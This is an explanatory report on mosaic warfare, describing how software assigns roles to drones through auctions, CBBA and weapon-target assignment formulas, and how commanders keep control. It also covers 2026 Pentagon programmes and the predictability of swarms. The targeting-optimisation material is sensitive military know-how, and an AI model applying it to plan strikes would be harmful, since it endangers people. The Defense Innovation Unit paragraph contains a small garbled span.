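# Human control of distributed, modular military forces and the risks of assigning roles by software

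## How military forces are split into parts that can be recombined

A distributed, modular military force consists of many fairly simple units, some with crews and many without, that are linked by networks and work in temporary teams. They take over jobs that armed forces have so far given to a small number of large ships, aircraft and ground formations. A human commander sets the task and approves the plan, while software works out which units should search, pass on messages or fire. In 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published a version of the idea called mosaic warfare, in which a commander can combine small units in many ways, like tiles in a mosaic. In 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition for software that could do part of the work of combining them.

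A commander who sends three destroyers knows roughly what they will do. It is less clear how much a commander knows about, and therefore controls, a team that software assembled an hour ago and may rearrange before the mission ends.

### Chains, roles and loops

In military terms, a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. A submarine can complete one alone. Its sonar detects a ship, its captain decides to attack, and its crew fires a torpedo and listens for the explosion. Other kill chains are split across several platforms. For example, a patrol aircraft might find a ship beyond the horizon of a destroyer's radar, and the destroyer then launches the missile. The aircraft and the destroyer can each operate alone, but together they can do something that neither could do separately. Engineers call such a combination a system of systems.

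A unit's role is the function it performs at a given moment, such as sensor, relay, decoy or strike. The term is of little use for the submarine, which fills nearly every role at once. In a force of simple units, a person or software has to assign the roles, and reassign them if the enemy shoots down the only drone with a working camera. Role assignment is dynamic if it can change during the mission.

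The remaining terms describe a person's role in relation to an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without approval and nobody can intervene. These phrases suit a single weapon: a drone that waits for approval before it fires has a human in the loop. They are ambiguous for a force with many parts, because "act" can then mean several things. For example, a commander may approve the plan at noon, and at one o'clock the software may swap the roles of two drones without further approval. Saying that such a force keeps a human in the loop is therefore unclear without specifying which act the human approves.

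### From the single platform to the mosaic

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, develops the DARPA idea at length. DARPA paid for the study, and Patt had earlier been deputy director of the DARPA office that announced the concept, so the study is best read as a well-informed argument for the concept. It is unusually explicit about how the concept would work. It describes the history of the kill chain in four successive stages, each looser than the one before.

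The starting point is the self-contained platform, such as a fighter with its own radar, its own weapons and a pilot who decides when to use them. It can find and attack a target without outside help, even if an enemy jams its radio. But fitting everything into one airframe makes each aircraft expensive and the fleet small.

The next type is the fixed system of systems, in which designers decide in advance which sensor passes what information to which shooter. This extends reach because the sensor and the weapon no longer have to be in the same place. But if the enemy destroys the one sensor built to feed a missile, another sensor nearby may be of no use because the pairing is fixed in the design.

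A kill web loosens the pairing by letting more units exchange information along more paths. Planners choose among the possible combinations before the mission. This appeals to them because an enemy has to account for every possible chain. In a hypothetical force where any of five sensors can feed any of four launchers through either of two command posts, there are 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 possible chains, compared with one in the fixed design.

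On paper, the mosaic force differs from the kill web only in that its units recombine during the mission. This matters greatly to a commander, because a person can review a kill web's chosen combination before anyone takes off, but a mosaic force may make the strike with a combination that did not exist when the commander approved the plan.

Clark and colleagues illustrate the change with strike fighters. They replace a section of fighters that fly together, each carrying everything it needs, with a single crewed fighter that serves mainly as an airborne command post. Long-range missiles and drones with sensors and jamming equipment accompany it. Each drone has limited capabilities but could switch between serving as a sensor, a decoy and a communications relay during the operation.

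Suppose three such drones fly ahead of the fighter, one searching, one drawing the attention of enemy radar and one relaying messages. If the enemy shoots down the searcher, the decoy can switch on its sensor and take over the search, leaving the team without a decoy but still able to search. If the enemy had instead shot down one of two conventional fighters, the force would have lost half of each capability, along with a crew. However, the crew of the fighter commanding the drones depends on radio links and software that conventional fighters could do without, and must keep track of what each drone is doing.

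The same exchange works at sea, where *Mosaic Warfare* replaces three destroyers with a frigate and several uncrewed vessels. It expects the share of simple units to grow over time and the large platforms to stay, and does not seek to replace whole fleets. For planning, it projects US procurement spending to 2035 at about $2.3 trillion and moves a tenth of it towards simpler units. After allowing for support equipment and programmes that the Pentagon could not easily cut short, it counts on roughly $100 billion.

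Commanders and their staffs would struggle to manage so many units with present methods, according to the paper. It proposes dividing the work between people and software, an arrangement it calls human command and machine control. The commander writes a task order, which tells the software what to do and within what limits. The software then collects offers from the available units, in a kind of auction, and proposes one or more courses of action, which are plans that name the units, their roles and the tactics. The commander picks one, or changes the order and tries again. The fourth stage is hardly usable without this software, so the whole idea depends more on how advanced the software is than on the drones.

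### What its proponents expect to gain

Supporters of modular forces argue that today's large platforms are few and costly, so commanders have to protect them by bunching them together, which makes them easier to find and limits what they can do. China, for example, has built anti-ship ballistic missiles to keep US aircraft carriers at a distance. A commander with more combinations to choose from could strike without the carrier, with drones and with missiles launched from submarines and uncrewed boats. An enemy who had prepared for a few known platforms would then be attacked by another route, which is what Clark and colleagues mean by adaptability.

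Spreading functions across units makes a force more resilient. If several units can fill a role, losing one does not end the mission. This helps when the enemy destroys units one at a time, but it gives less protection when something all the units share fails.

Proponents of modular forces value them most for confusing the enemy. They borrow from the US military theorist John Boyd, who described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and thought the way to win was to wreck the enemy's orientation. They argue that satellites and cheap sensors have made it almost impossible to hide a force, so a force should let the enemy see it but not understand it. An opponent who cannot tell which drone is the decoy, or which of many possible chains is the real attack, defends the wrong place or reacts too late.

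They add that simple units are easier to upgrade, which is a slower, institutional benefit. In the roughly thirty years it took to develop the F-22 fighter, Soviet and then Russian engineers brought out six generations of the air defences it had to face. The authors call this unsurprising, since a system that does one or two things is quicker to build than a fighter that does many. The comparison is decent evidence that simple equipment improves faster. It doesn't show whether a team of simple units, recombined under fire, fights better than the fighter. For that, the authors relied on three wargames that used a much simplified stand-in for the software.

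Splitting forces into small units that can recombine creates several problems. The units carry little fuel and have no crew aboard to repair them. US forces use many incompatible communications standards, and units that cannot communicate with each other cannot recombine. More research is needed on how to supply a force whose makeup keeps changing.

The most interesting concession concerns predictability. "Situations requiring predictability and the frequent use of human operators", they write, may suit traditional crewed units better, and they name security and counter-insurgency operations. If a regional power threatens a neighbour or a sea lane, US leaders might do better to send destroyers and patrol aircraft. Everyone knows how these behave, and that can reassure an ally or warn off an opponent in a way that a shifting swarm cannot. (They make an exception for some guard duties, such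 as protecting a base against terrorists, where uncertainty helps the defender.)

This concession matters more than its single paragraph in the paper suggests, because what confuses the enemy also makes the force hard to understand for allies, civilians and possibly the commander who sent it. *Mosaic Warfare* treats confusion almost entirely as the enemy's problem. It does say that some of the software's plans will look unfamiliar to commanders on its own side, who will need reasons to trust them. Its suggestions, which are sensible but were still only proposals in 2020, are that the software should explain its plans and that armed forces should introduce it gradually, first as an adviser.

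### What exists at the end of 2026

*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Korea Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Mick Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, notes that Ukraine and Russia have each set up a service-level drone organisation in the past couple of years, Ukraine's being the Unmanned Systems Forces. This is strong evidence that cheap uncrewed systems matter, but weak evidence for the mosaic idea, because an army can use hundreds of thousands of drones with a pilot for each one and no software that moves them between roles.

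According to Clark and colleagues, China's armed forces have gone furthest with the second of the four stages. They say the People's Liberation Army has built a comprehensive system of systems aimed at the weak points of US forces, but they think a mosaic force could beat it because it is "relatively inflexible". Clark and colleagues advocate the mosaic design, and they made this judgement in 2020. They also say that China and Russia rely more than the United States does on modular, limited-function equipment, which suggests that China may be closer to a more flexible arrangement than the word "inflexible" implies.

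The United States has already tried mass production, with mixed results. Its Replicator programme, which began in 2023, was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. It fell short, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Some problems were mechanical, such as a faulty rudder on a boat. More relevant to recombination, the software often failed in field exercises to identify targets or coordinate fleets of vehicles, and the programme struggled to get drones from different companies to work together. A Pentagon analysis also found many of the systems vulnerable to jamming of GPS and communications. The account rests largely on unnamed sources. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, said the programme was better than its reputation.

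The Pentagon's next attempt focuses directly on the software. On 13 January 2026 its Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had taken over Replicator. The competition offers up to $100 million in pr等 money. DIU (2026) asked for software that turns a commander's instructions, given by voice, text or touch, into orders for air, land and sea vehicles of any make. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and are eliminated if they fail one.

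According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the instructions require entrants' software to interpret an order to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line. The software must also keep working when the link to the operator is intermittent, and show the operator accurately how good that link is, "preventing false assumptions of control". Frank Donovan, the general who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. DIU's public notice includes no measure of that understanding.

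Breaking Defense described the rounds as running consecutively over about six months. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the department announced that it had "advanced" the programme, in the words of Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), but it named no winner. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators have tested entries live, assessing whether the software reduces the operator's workload and can handle a range of vehicles, and that the department will publish results when the competition ends. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how well any entry performs. The programme still aims to let one operator command a mixed fleet.

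Two public demonstrations show parts of this approach. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon's research branch flew four drones, a leader and three expendable attackers, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video says that the leader drone will "identify what needs to be hit", which suggests that the drone chooses the targets. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. These accounts can both be true if the operator chose the tanks and the drone then recognised them. Neither describes a drone changing its role, so they are evidence of coordination but not of recombination.

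The second demonstration comes closer to the fourth stage. In February, the Californian start-up Scout AI (2026) showed a film of its software coordinating one ground vehicle and several drones. The software drew up a plan, which a commander approved. When one drone found the target vehicle, the software redirected the others and adjusted their tasks while an operator supervised. This account comes from the company, which gives no failure rate and describes no trial of its claim that the software copes with degraded communications.

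The organisation that would buy and staff such forces is further from existing than the autumn's headlines suggested. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he called for a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and cheap autonomous ones, which is close to the gradual mixture that Clark and colleagues had in mind. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services is to set up its own component. The command would support the existing regional commands, which would continue to direct the fighting.

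The command "remains a concept", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it on his own authority, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need a new law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December the Pentagon set milestones for having the command in place by October 2027, while Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for it in the final bill as "tenuous".

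A small office oversees all US uncrewed programmes. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) created it with the memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, which acknowledges that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". The US Army wants autonomous systems in its formations by fiscal year 2028. However, MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates LaNeve to Lead Army Amid Autonomous Systems Push* reports that the Army has returned its experimental drone battalion to ordinary infantry work. The Army's chief technology officer said the battalion had always been temporary.

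Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are preparing the new command, promised in a letter of 19 October that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems survive, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* points out that the letter does not specify when operational testing will begin.

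## How software assigns roles to units

The software at the centre of a mosaic force has to match units to tasks. Operations researchers have worked on military versions of this problem since the 1950s, and they and roboticists have good methods for solving it. These methods represent the commander's wishes and each unit's abilities as numbers. If those numbers are set differently, the software can choose a different drone for a strike, even if nothing on the battlefield has changed.

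### From a task order to a plan

In the wargames that Clark and colleagues ran to test the mosaic idea, commanders typed each task order into a text interface. The order described the task and its context, and gave the task's location, timing, priority and acceptable risk. Commanders also entered an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness, and chose which units the software could use from those within reach of communications.

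In the full system they propose, the software would then query each unit. A drone might reply with its position, speed, mechanical condition and equipment, which the software would turn into a score for how well the drone could do the job. If the drone computes the score itself, engineers call it a bid. For example, a drone with a working camera five kilometres from a search area should bid higher than an identical drone fifty kilometres away. The software uses the scores to work out the courses of action it offers the commander.

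A small example with invented scores shows how the matching works. Three drones must fill three roles, one each, and a higher score means a drone is better at that role.

| Drone | Search | Relay | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 8 |

There are six ways to fill the roles. In the best one, A searches, B relays and C strikes, for a total of 8 + 8 + 8 = 24. C is the best searcher, but A searches nearly as well and is very poor at striking. The second-best assignment has A relay, B strike and C search, for a total of 23.

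### Why the best plan can be hard to find

A computer can check six plans instantly, but the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of units. Clark and colleagues write that their control system could "exhaustively assess combinations of force elements and tactics", which is plausible only for small forces. If each of twenty units can take any of five roles, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, without counting different tactics. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 26 hours to check them all.

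Software can often find the best plan without checking every possible one. The Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, does this when each unit takes one role and the value of a plan is the sum of its scores. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, so an ordinary computer can match thousands of them.

The 2004 paper *A Formal Analysis and Taxonomy of Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, by the roboticists Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić, explains when this shortcut applies. It sorts problems into eight types by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the software assigns tasks only for the present or also plans ahead. The three-drone example belongs to the simplest type (one task per robot, one robot per task, no planning ahead), which is the only one with a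 known fast and exact method.

A mosaic force would rarely fit that type. A drone may search and relay signals at the same time, a strike may need one unit to find the target and another to hit it, and a mission can last for hours. Gerkey and Matarić also acknowledge that their classification leaves out cases in which the value of one robot's task depends on what the others are doing. Such dependence is normal in a kill chain, where even a unit that strikes very well is useless if no other unit finds the target.

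The best-studied military version is the weapon-target assignment problem, in which a commander has to distribute a limited stock of weapons among several targets. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, write it as

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} q_{ij}^{\,x_{ij}} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le W_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

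where every $x_{ij}$ is zero or a positive whole number. $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of type $i$ that the plan sends against it. One such weapon destroys the target with probability $p_{ij}$, so the target survives it with probability $q_{ij} = 1 - p_{ij}$. Multiplying these survival probabilities gives the chance that the target survives everything fired at it. The whole sum is therefore the target value that the commander should expect to be left afterwards. The condition on the right says that a plan can't use more than the $W_i$ weapons of type $i$ in stock.

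Suppose there are two targets, worth 10 and 6, and three identical missiles, each with an even chance of destroying its target. Firing two missiles at the first target and one at the second leaves an expected surviving value of 10 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.5. Firing all three at the first target leaves 10 × 0.125 + 6 = 7.25, which is worse because the first two missiles would probably have destroyed that target already.

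Larger cases quickly become difficult. With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ possible allocations, or about 10²⁶. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. According to Ahuja and colleagues, no exact method before theirs could solve even a 20-weapon, 20-target case, except under special conditions such as identical weapons.

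They used branch and bound. The program splits the possible plans into groups and calculates a limit on how good the plans in each group could be. If the limit is worse than a plan the program already has, it discards the whole group without examining it. This gave exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. For up to 200 of each, they used a faster method that starts with a decent plan and improves it by exchanging weapons between targets. It came very close to the optimum within a few seconds.

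Exact methods have improved since then. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, use a more advanced form of branch and bound. Researchers should therefore be more careful with the common claim that exact solutions are impractical. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) still makes this claim about large problems with several objectives, where it is easier to defend.

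The basic formula also leaves out some features of real engagements. Planners may want missiles to arrive at particular times, and the chance of a hit changes as targets move. A defender may also want to hold some weapons back until they know which targets survived the first salvo. Above all, weapons must be assigned before the incoming targets reach their goals, so most methods look for a nearly optimal answer that can be found in time, as Mobility Engineering Tech's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* explains.

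### Auctions in order of priority

Auctions are a common way to find a reasonable assignment quickly. In the mosaic wargames, the software took tasks in the commander's order of priority. Units bid on each task according to how well they could complete it within the limits of the task order, and the software used the bids to assign units. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing service, which picks a driver who has a suitable car and can reach the passenger sooner than other drivers.

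In the three-drone example, suppose the commander ranks search first, relay second and strike third. C wins search with a bid of 9. B then beats A for relay by 8 to 7. That leaves A for the strike, where it scores only 2, so the total is 19. If the commander puts strike first, C wins it with 8, and A and B take search and relay. The total is then 24, the highest possible.

The table shows the result for every ranking.

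| Commander's ranking | Searches | Relays | Strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, relay, strike | C | B | A | 19 |
| Search, strike, relay | C | A | B | 23 |
| Relay, search, strike | C | B | A | 19 |
| Relay, strike, search | A | B | C | 24 |
| Strike, search, relay | A | B | C | 24 |
| Strike, relay, search | A | B | C | 24 |

The scores are the same in every row, yet any of the three drones can be assigned the strike. A commander who ranks search first probably means that finding the target matters most. The commander could easily miss that this ranking can also give the strike to the drone least suited to it.

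The auction loses points because it fills one role without checking whether a later role needs the same drone more. With three drones, the software could easily fix this by running the auction in all six orders and keeping the best result. With ten tasks, there are more than 3.6 million orders, so the software could try only some. The wargame software offered commanders three courses of action, each covering all the tasks they had ordered. This gives them some protection against a single bad plan if the three differ enough.

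The stand-in software lacked the modelling and simulation of a real control system and described the units in extremely simplified terms. The wargames therefore usefully illustrate how commanders might work with such an auction, but they are weak evidence that it would produce good plans in a real war.

### Auctions without an auctioneer

In the simplest auction, one central program collects all the bids, which gives the enemy an obvious target. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a method that doesn't need a central program, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). Every unit runs the same program and exchanges messages only with its neighbours. Each unit repeats two steps.

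1. **Building a bundle.** The unit adds tasks to its own list, called a bundle, one at a time. It considers only tasks for which its bid beats the highest bid it knows of, and picks the one that adds most to its score. It stops when the list is full or it can't outbid anyone.
2. **Reaching consensus.** The unit and its neighbours exchange the highest bid they know of for each task, together with the name of the bidder. If another unit has bid more for a task on its list, the unit drops that task and all the tasks it added later. It has to drop the later ones because it calculated their scores on the assumption that it would also do the earlier one. It then goes back to the first step.

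The process ends when the lists stop changing. In the three-drone example, with room for one task on each list, A first bids 8 for search, B bids 8 for relay and C bids 9 for search. When A receives C's higher bid, it gives up search. It can't take relay either, because its 7 loses to B's 8, so it takes strike with a bid of 2. B and C would both be much better than A at striking, but their lists are already full with tasks that score higher for them, so the total is 19 again.

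Here the commander's priorities affect the assignments only if someone builds them into the scores. For example, if the commander weights strike 25% more, C's strike score rises from 8 to 10. C then bids for strike instead of search, B loses strike to C and takes relay, and A searches. By the original scores, this is the plan worth 24.

Choi and colleagues prove that the process settles on a plan in which no two units have the same task, and that the plan's total score is at least 50% of the best possible. The three-drone plan scored 19 out of a possible 24, or 79%. A contrived example comes closer to the 50% limit. Suppose drone D scores 10 for one task and 9 for another, while drone E scores 9 for the first task and 0 for the second. D takes the first task and E is left with the second, for a total of 10. Swapping the tasks would score 18, so the plan achieves about 56% of the best possible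 score.

The 50% guarantee holds only if the units form a connected network, so that news of a bid eventually reaches all of them. The units also need the same, accurate picture of the situation. If they disagree about where a target is, for instance, CBBA still produces a plan without conflicts, but the plan may fall below 50%. Finally, the scores must have diminishing marginal gain, which means that a task never becomes more valuable to a unit because the unit has already taken on other tasks. Two adjacent search areas may break this condition, because a drone that has taken on the first has a shorter flight to the second, which makes the second more valuable to it.

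The problem is worse for kill chains, in which every step must succeed. Suppose the scores in the example are chances of success in tenths, the chances are independent, and the attack works only if all three drones succeed. The best plan then has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of success. The CBBA plan has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 14%, chance. It achieves 79% of the best total score but only 28% of the best chance of success. CBBA's guarantee covers only the total score. In the basic algorithm each unit scores only its own tasks, so A's low bid for strike doesn't reflect that a poor striker wastes the work of the other two drones.

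Engineers can adapt CBBA to some scores that don't strictly satisfy the condition of diminishing marginal gain. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) does this for satellites that plan observations. The software adjusts, or "warps", the bids so that the satellites can still reach agreement, but a bid may then no longer equal the real value of the observation. The algorithm's usual stopping condition also needed so much computation that the satellites couldn't have finished bidding in time to make their schedule.

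Several other variants are designed to make such auctions faster or better suited to changing conditions. In the sequential greedy method, a close relative of CBBA, all robots score the remaining tasks and agree on the best pairing of robot and task, so they fill only one task per round. *Threshold Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Operations* (2019) speeds this up by letting robots take several tasks in parallel if the tasks' value meets a threshold, which falls over time. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) builds on a version of CBBA designed for units whose messages arrive at irregular times.

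To assign roles dynamically, the software has to repeat the calculation during the mission. *Distributed Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) does this at every time step. Each unit picks the target for which it adds the most value, resolves conflicts with the other units, and moves. The process then repeats from the new positions. A target can therefore pass between units several times before one of them reaches it.

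As an alternative to auctions, *A Games-in-Games Approach to Mosaic Command and Control Design* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) models the units as players in a game who adjust to each other and to an attacker. In the paper's simulations, a network of air and ground vehicles stayed connected despite jamming, which is a different task from choosing which unit should strike.

### Newer algorithms and machine learning

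Conventional algorithms are still improving. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks instead of single ones. In the median case, their plans came roughly 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the optimum than CBBA's. Even with many tasks per robot, the plans stayed above about 90% of the optimum, and the robots agreed within 14 rounds. The new method reduces travel by keeping nearby tasks together, whereas CBBA adds tasks one by one without considering the whole route.

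Faster hardware also helps. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) runs an evolutionary algorithm on a graphics processor. The algorithm repeatedly varies a large set of candidate plans and keeps the better ones. On one standard mathematical test, it took about 10 seconds on average, compared with 18 to 651 seconds for five other algorithms. The paper also applies the method to weapon-target assignment, and says commanders typically need an answer to that problem within a few seconds.

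A learned allocator would have to beat methods like these to be worth the extra uncertainty. Machine learning can also supply just the scores and leave the matching to a conventional algorithm. Clark and colleagues propose something close to this, with a trained model that would predict how likely each course of action is to succeed. Such a model could be much faster than a detailed physical simulation, which might take minutes when the commander has seconds.

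The paper acknowledges that deep neural networks need large amounts of data that closely resemble the real situation. An armed force that wants to jam an enemy's air defence radars may have little data, some of it from simulated radars. Clark and colleagues suggest other learning techniques for such cases. They also concede that it's hard to trace a learned prediction back to the data behind it. An engineer who wrote the scoring rule in the three-drone example could explain that A got a 2 for strike because it is far away or carries a small warhead. She may be unable to give such a simple reason for a learned score.

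A trained model can also choose the assignment directly. A model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulation) does most of its computing before the mission and can respond quickly during it. A language model can read a list of units and tasks and write a plan, or help turn a commander's spoken instructions into a task order. Neither method has a proof like CBBA's unless its designers combine it with an algorithm that has one. A language model might give one drone two incompatible roles, or assign a drone that the enemy has already shot down.

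Designers can add a conventional program that checks the model's output and rejects such plans. This catches impossible assignments but can miss bad ones that are possible. The plan that scores 19 would pass, because each drone has exactly one role and every role has a drone. To reject it, the checking program would need to calculate a better plan for comparison, and it may then be simpler to use the better plan.

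### Who chooses the numbers

Some of the numbers in these calculations are estimates of fact, such as the chance that a missile hits its target, and tests can show that an estimate is too high. Others, such as the value of each target, express what somebody wants, so missile tests cannot establish whether they are right. In the missile example, the targets were worth 10 and 6, and the best plan sent two missiles at the first. If the commander decides that the second target is worth 12, the best plan sends two missiles at the second instead.

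Even with better algorithms, people still have to judge how much each role matters. Suppose the software for the three drones always finds the plan with the highest weighted total. If all roles count equally, C strikes. If search counts three times as much as the other roles, the plan in which C searches, A relays and B strikes wins by 41 to 40.

It is often unclear how to weigh two aims against each other. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* treats weapon-target assignment as a problem with two objectives, leaving as few targets as possible and using as few weapons as possible. An algorithm can find the plans that can't improve on one objective without doing worse on the other, but somebody still has to choose among them. Whether to fire another missile for a 95% chance of stopping a target instead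 of a 90% chance depends on what the target might hit and what the ship may have to shoot at later.

Settings that look purely technical can also involve value judgements. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) varied the maximum number of tasks on each robot's list. With perfect communications, raising the limit from 1 to 12 cut the robots' total effort by 19.0% under an asynchronous version of CBBA, but it took 45.6% longer to finish the last task because a few robots did more of the work. Two other algorithms followed the same pattern, and for one of them the finishing time nearly doubled. A commander short of fuel would want long lists, while one who needs to find a missile launcher before it fires would want short ones. If an engineer fixes the limit in advance, the commander may never learn that there was a choice.

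*Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) makes a similar setting explicit. Each additional task in a robot's bundle counts for less than the one before, at a discount the designer chooses, partly to spread the work more fairly between robots. If each task counts for 80% of the previous one, three equal tasks are worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 instead of 3. In a military force, the discount would tend to spread tasks over more drones. That might use more fuel, but losing one drone would interrupt fewer tasks.

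In the mosaic wargames, commanders could change several of the important settings: the relative priority of tasks, the estimate of the enemy, the amount of reconnaissance equipment in each team and the preference for crewed or uncrewed units. That preference is partly a judgement about how much risk to their own people they would accept. If they disliked all three plans, they couldn't create their own and had to change the task orders and run the software again. This rule was meant to stop them from falling back on familiar tactics.

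The game's designers also decided for the teams how to score plans. They gave each plan a "figure of merit", a single number that combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the criteria in the task order. Clark and colleagues say the figure wasn't a true measure of the force's capability, but the teams focused on it when they chose between plans.

Manufacturers could also influence which unit gets a role, if each unit calculates its own bids. If different companies build A and C, an 8 from A has to mean the same as an 8 from C, or the auction will favour the company whose software sets higher bids. A company might benefit from optimistic bids, because commanders would use its drones more often. Armed forces that buy from many suppliers would probably need a common scoring rule and a way of comparing bids with later results.

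The basic weapon-target formula has no term for harm to bystanders. Designers can add a penalty, which lowers the score of an option that endangers bystanders, but a valuable enough target can outweigh the penalty. They can also add a constraint, which rules the option out whatever its score. Ahuja and colleagues note that their methods can easily handle some constraints, such as a limit on the number of weapons sent against one target.

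A constraint is usually the better way to rule out something a commander would never accept, but it can cause a simple auction to miss a plan that obeys it. Suppose the commander forbids A to strike because its camera can't reliably tell a military truck from a bus. If the tasks come in the order search, relay, strike, the auction still gives search to C and relay to B. It then finds no drone for the strike and reports that the task is impossible, even though the best plan, in which C strikes, obeys the rule. A commander who doesn't know this might lift the restriction on A.

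## What changing roles does to predictability

Even if the software for the three drones works as designed, a commander may be unable to predict which drone will strike an hour from now. How much this matters depends on what the commander needs to predict.

### Outcome, group and unit

Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. A commander may want to predict whether the mission will succeed, how the group will behave or what one particular drone will do, and some of these can be much easier to predict than others. Suppose ten identical drones divide ten search areas among themselves, one each, and each drone is equally likely to take any area. The commander has only a one-in-ten chance of guessing where a given drone will go, but can be sure that the group will cover all ten areas if nothing breaks. If the mission is to find a missile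 launcher, success depends mostly on whether there is one in those areas.

A contributor to the *Responsible AI Symposium*, hosted by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, argues that, in general, single drones can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. This is easy to accept in a search but less reassuring in a strike, because one drone that hits the wrong building can kill people even if the rest of the swarm works as intended.

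*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines predictability as how well an operator can foresee the way a swarm as a whole will interpret an instruction and carry it out. It treats the operator's ability to step in and change the swarm's behaviour as a separate quality. The distinction is useful because a commander might foresee exactly what a swarm will do and still have no means of stopping it.

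Predictability is also a matter of degree and could in theory be expressed as a probability, according to IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. That probability applies only within the limits of the task the system was designed for. Testers who find that a drone behaves as expected in 95% of searches have learned little about how it will behave once software reassigns it to strike targets.

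*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), another UNIDIR study, distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if people can tell what it will do, and understandable if they can tell why it does it. A commander who has watched the auction software many times may know that the ranking "search, relay, strike" always gives the strike to drone A, without knowing why. An engineer may understand every line of the software but be unable to predict the plan, because she doesn't know what scores the drones will report in an hour.

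Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, argues that users who don't understand a system well enough will also lose predictability. That claim is too strong for a routine task, where experience can be enough to predict what the system will do, but it is more convincing for a force whose makeup keeps changing. When a fourth drone joins the team, the commander's experience with three is a poor guide, and only someone who understands the auction can work out whether A will still be assigned the strike. According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a suitable level of understandability or predictability.

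### More arrangements than anyone can review

If each of 20 units can take any of 4 roles, there are 4²⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.1 trillion. If the software can reassign all the roles once during the mission, there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible pairs of starting and later arrangements, far more than anyone could review.

*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a review of the technical literature for a European network of disarmament think tanks, describes the same difficulty in swarms. The number of interactions within a swarm grows exponentially as units join, which engineers call the state-space explosion. This makes errors hard to find and reproduce.

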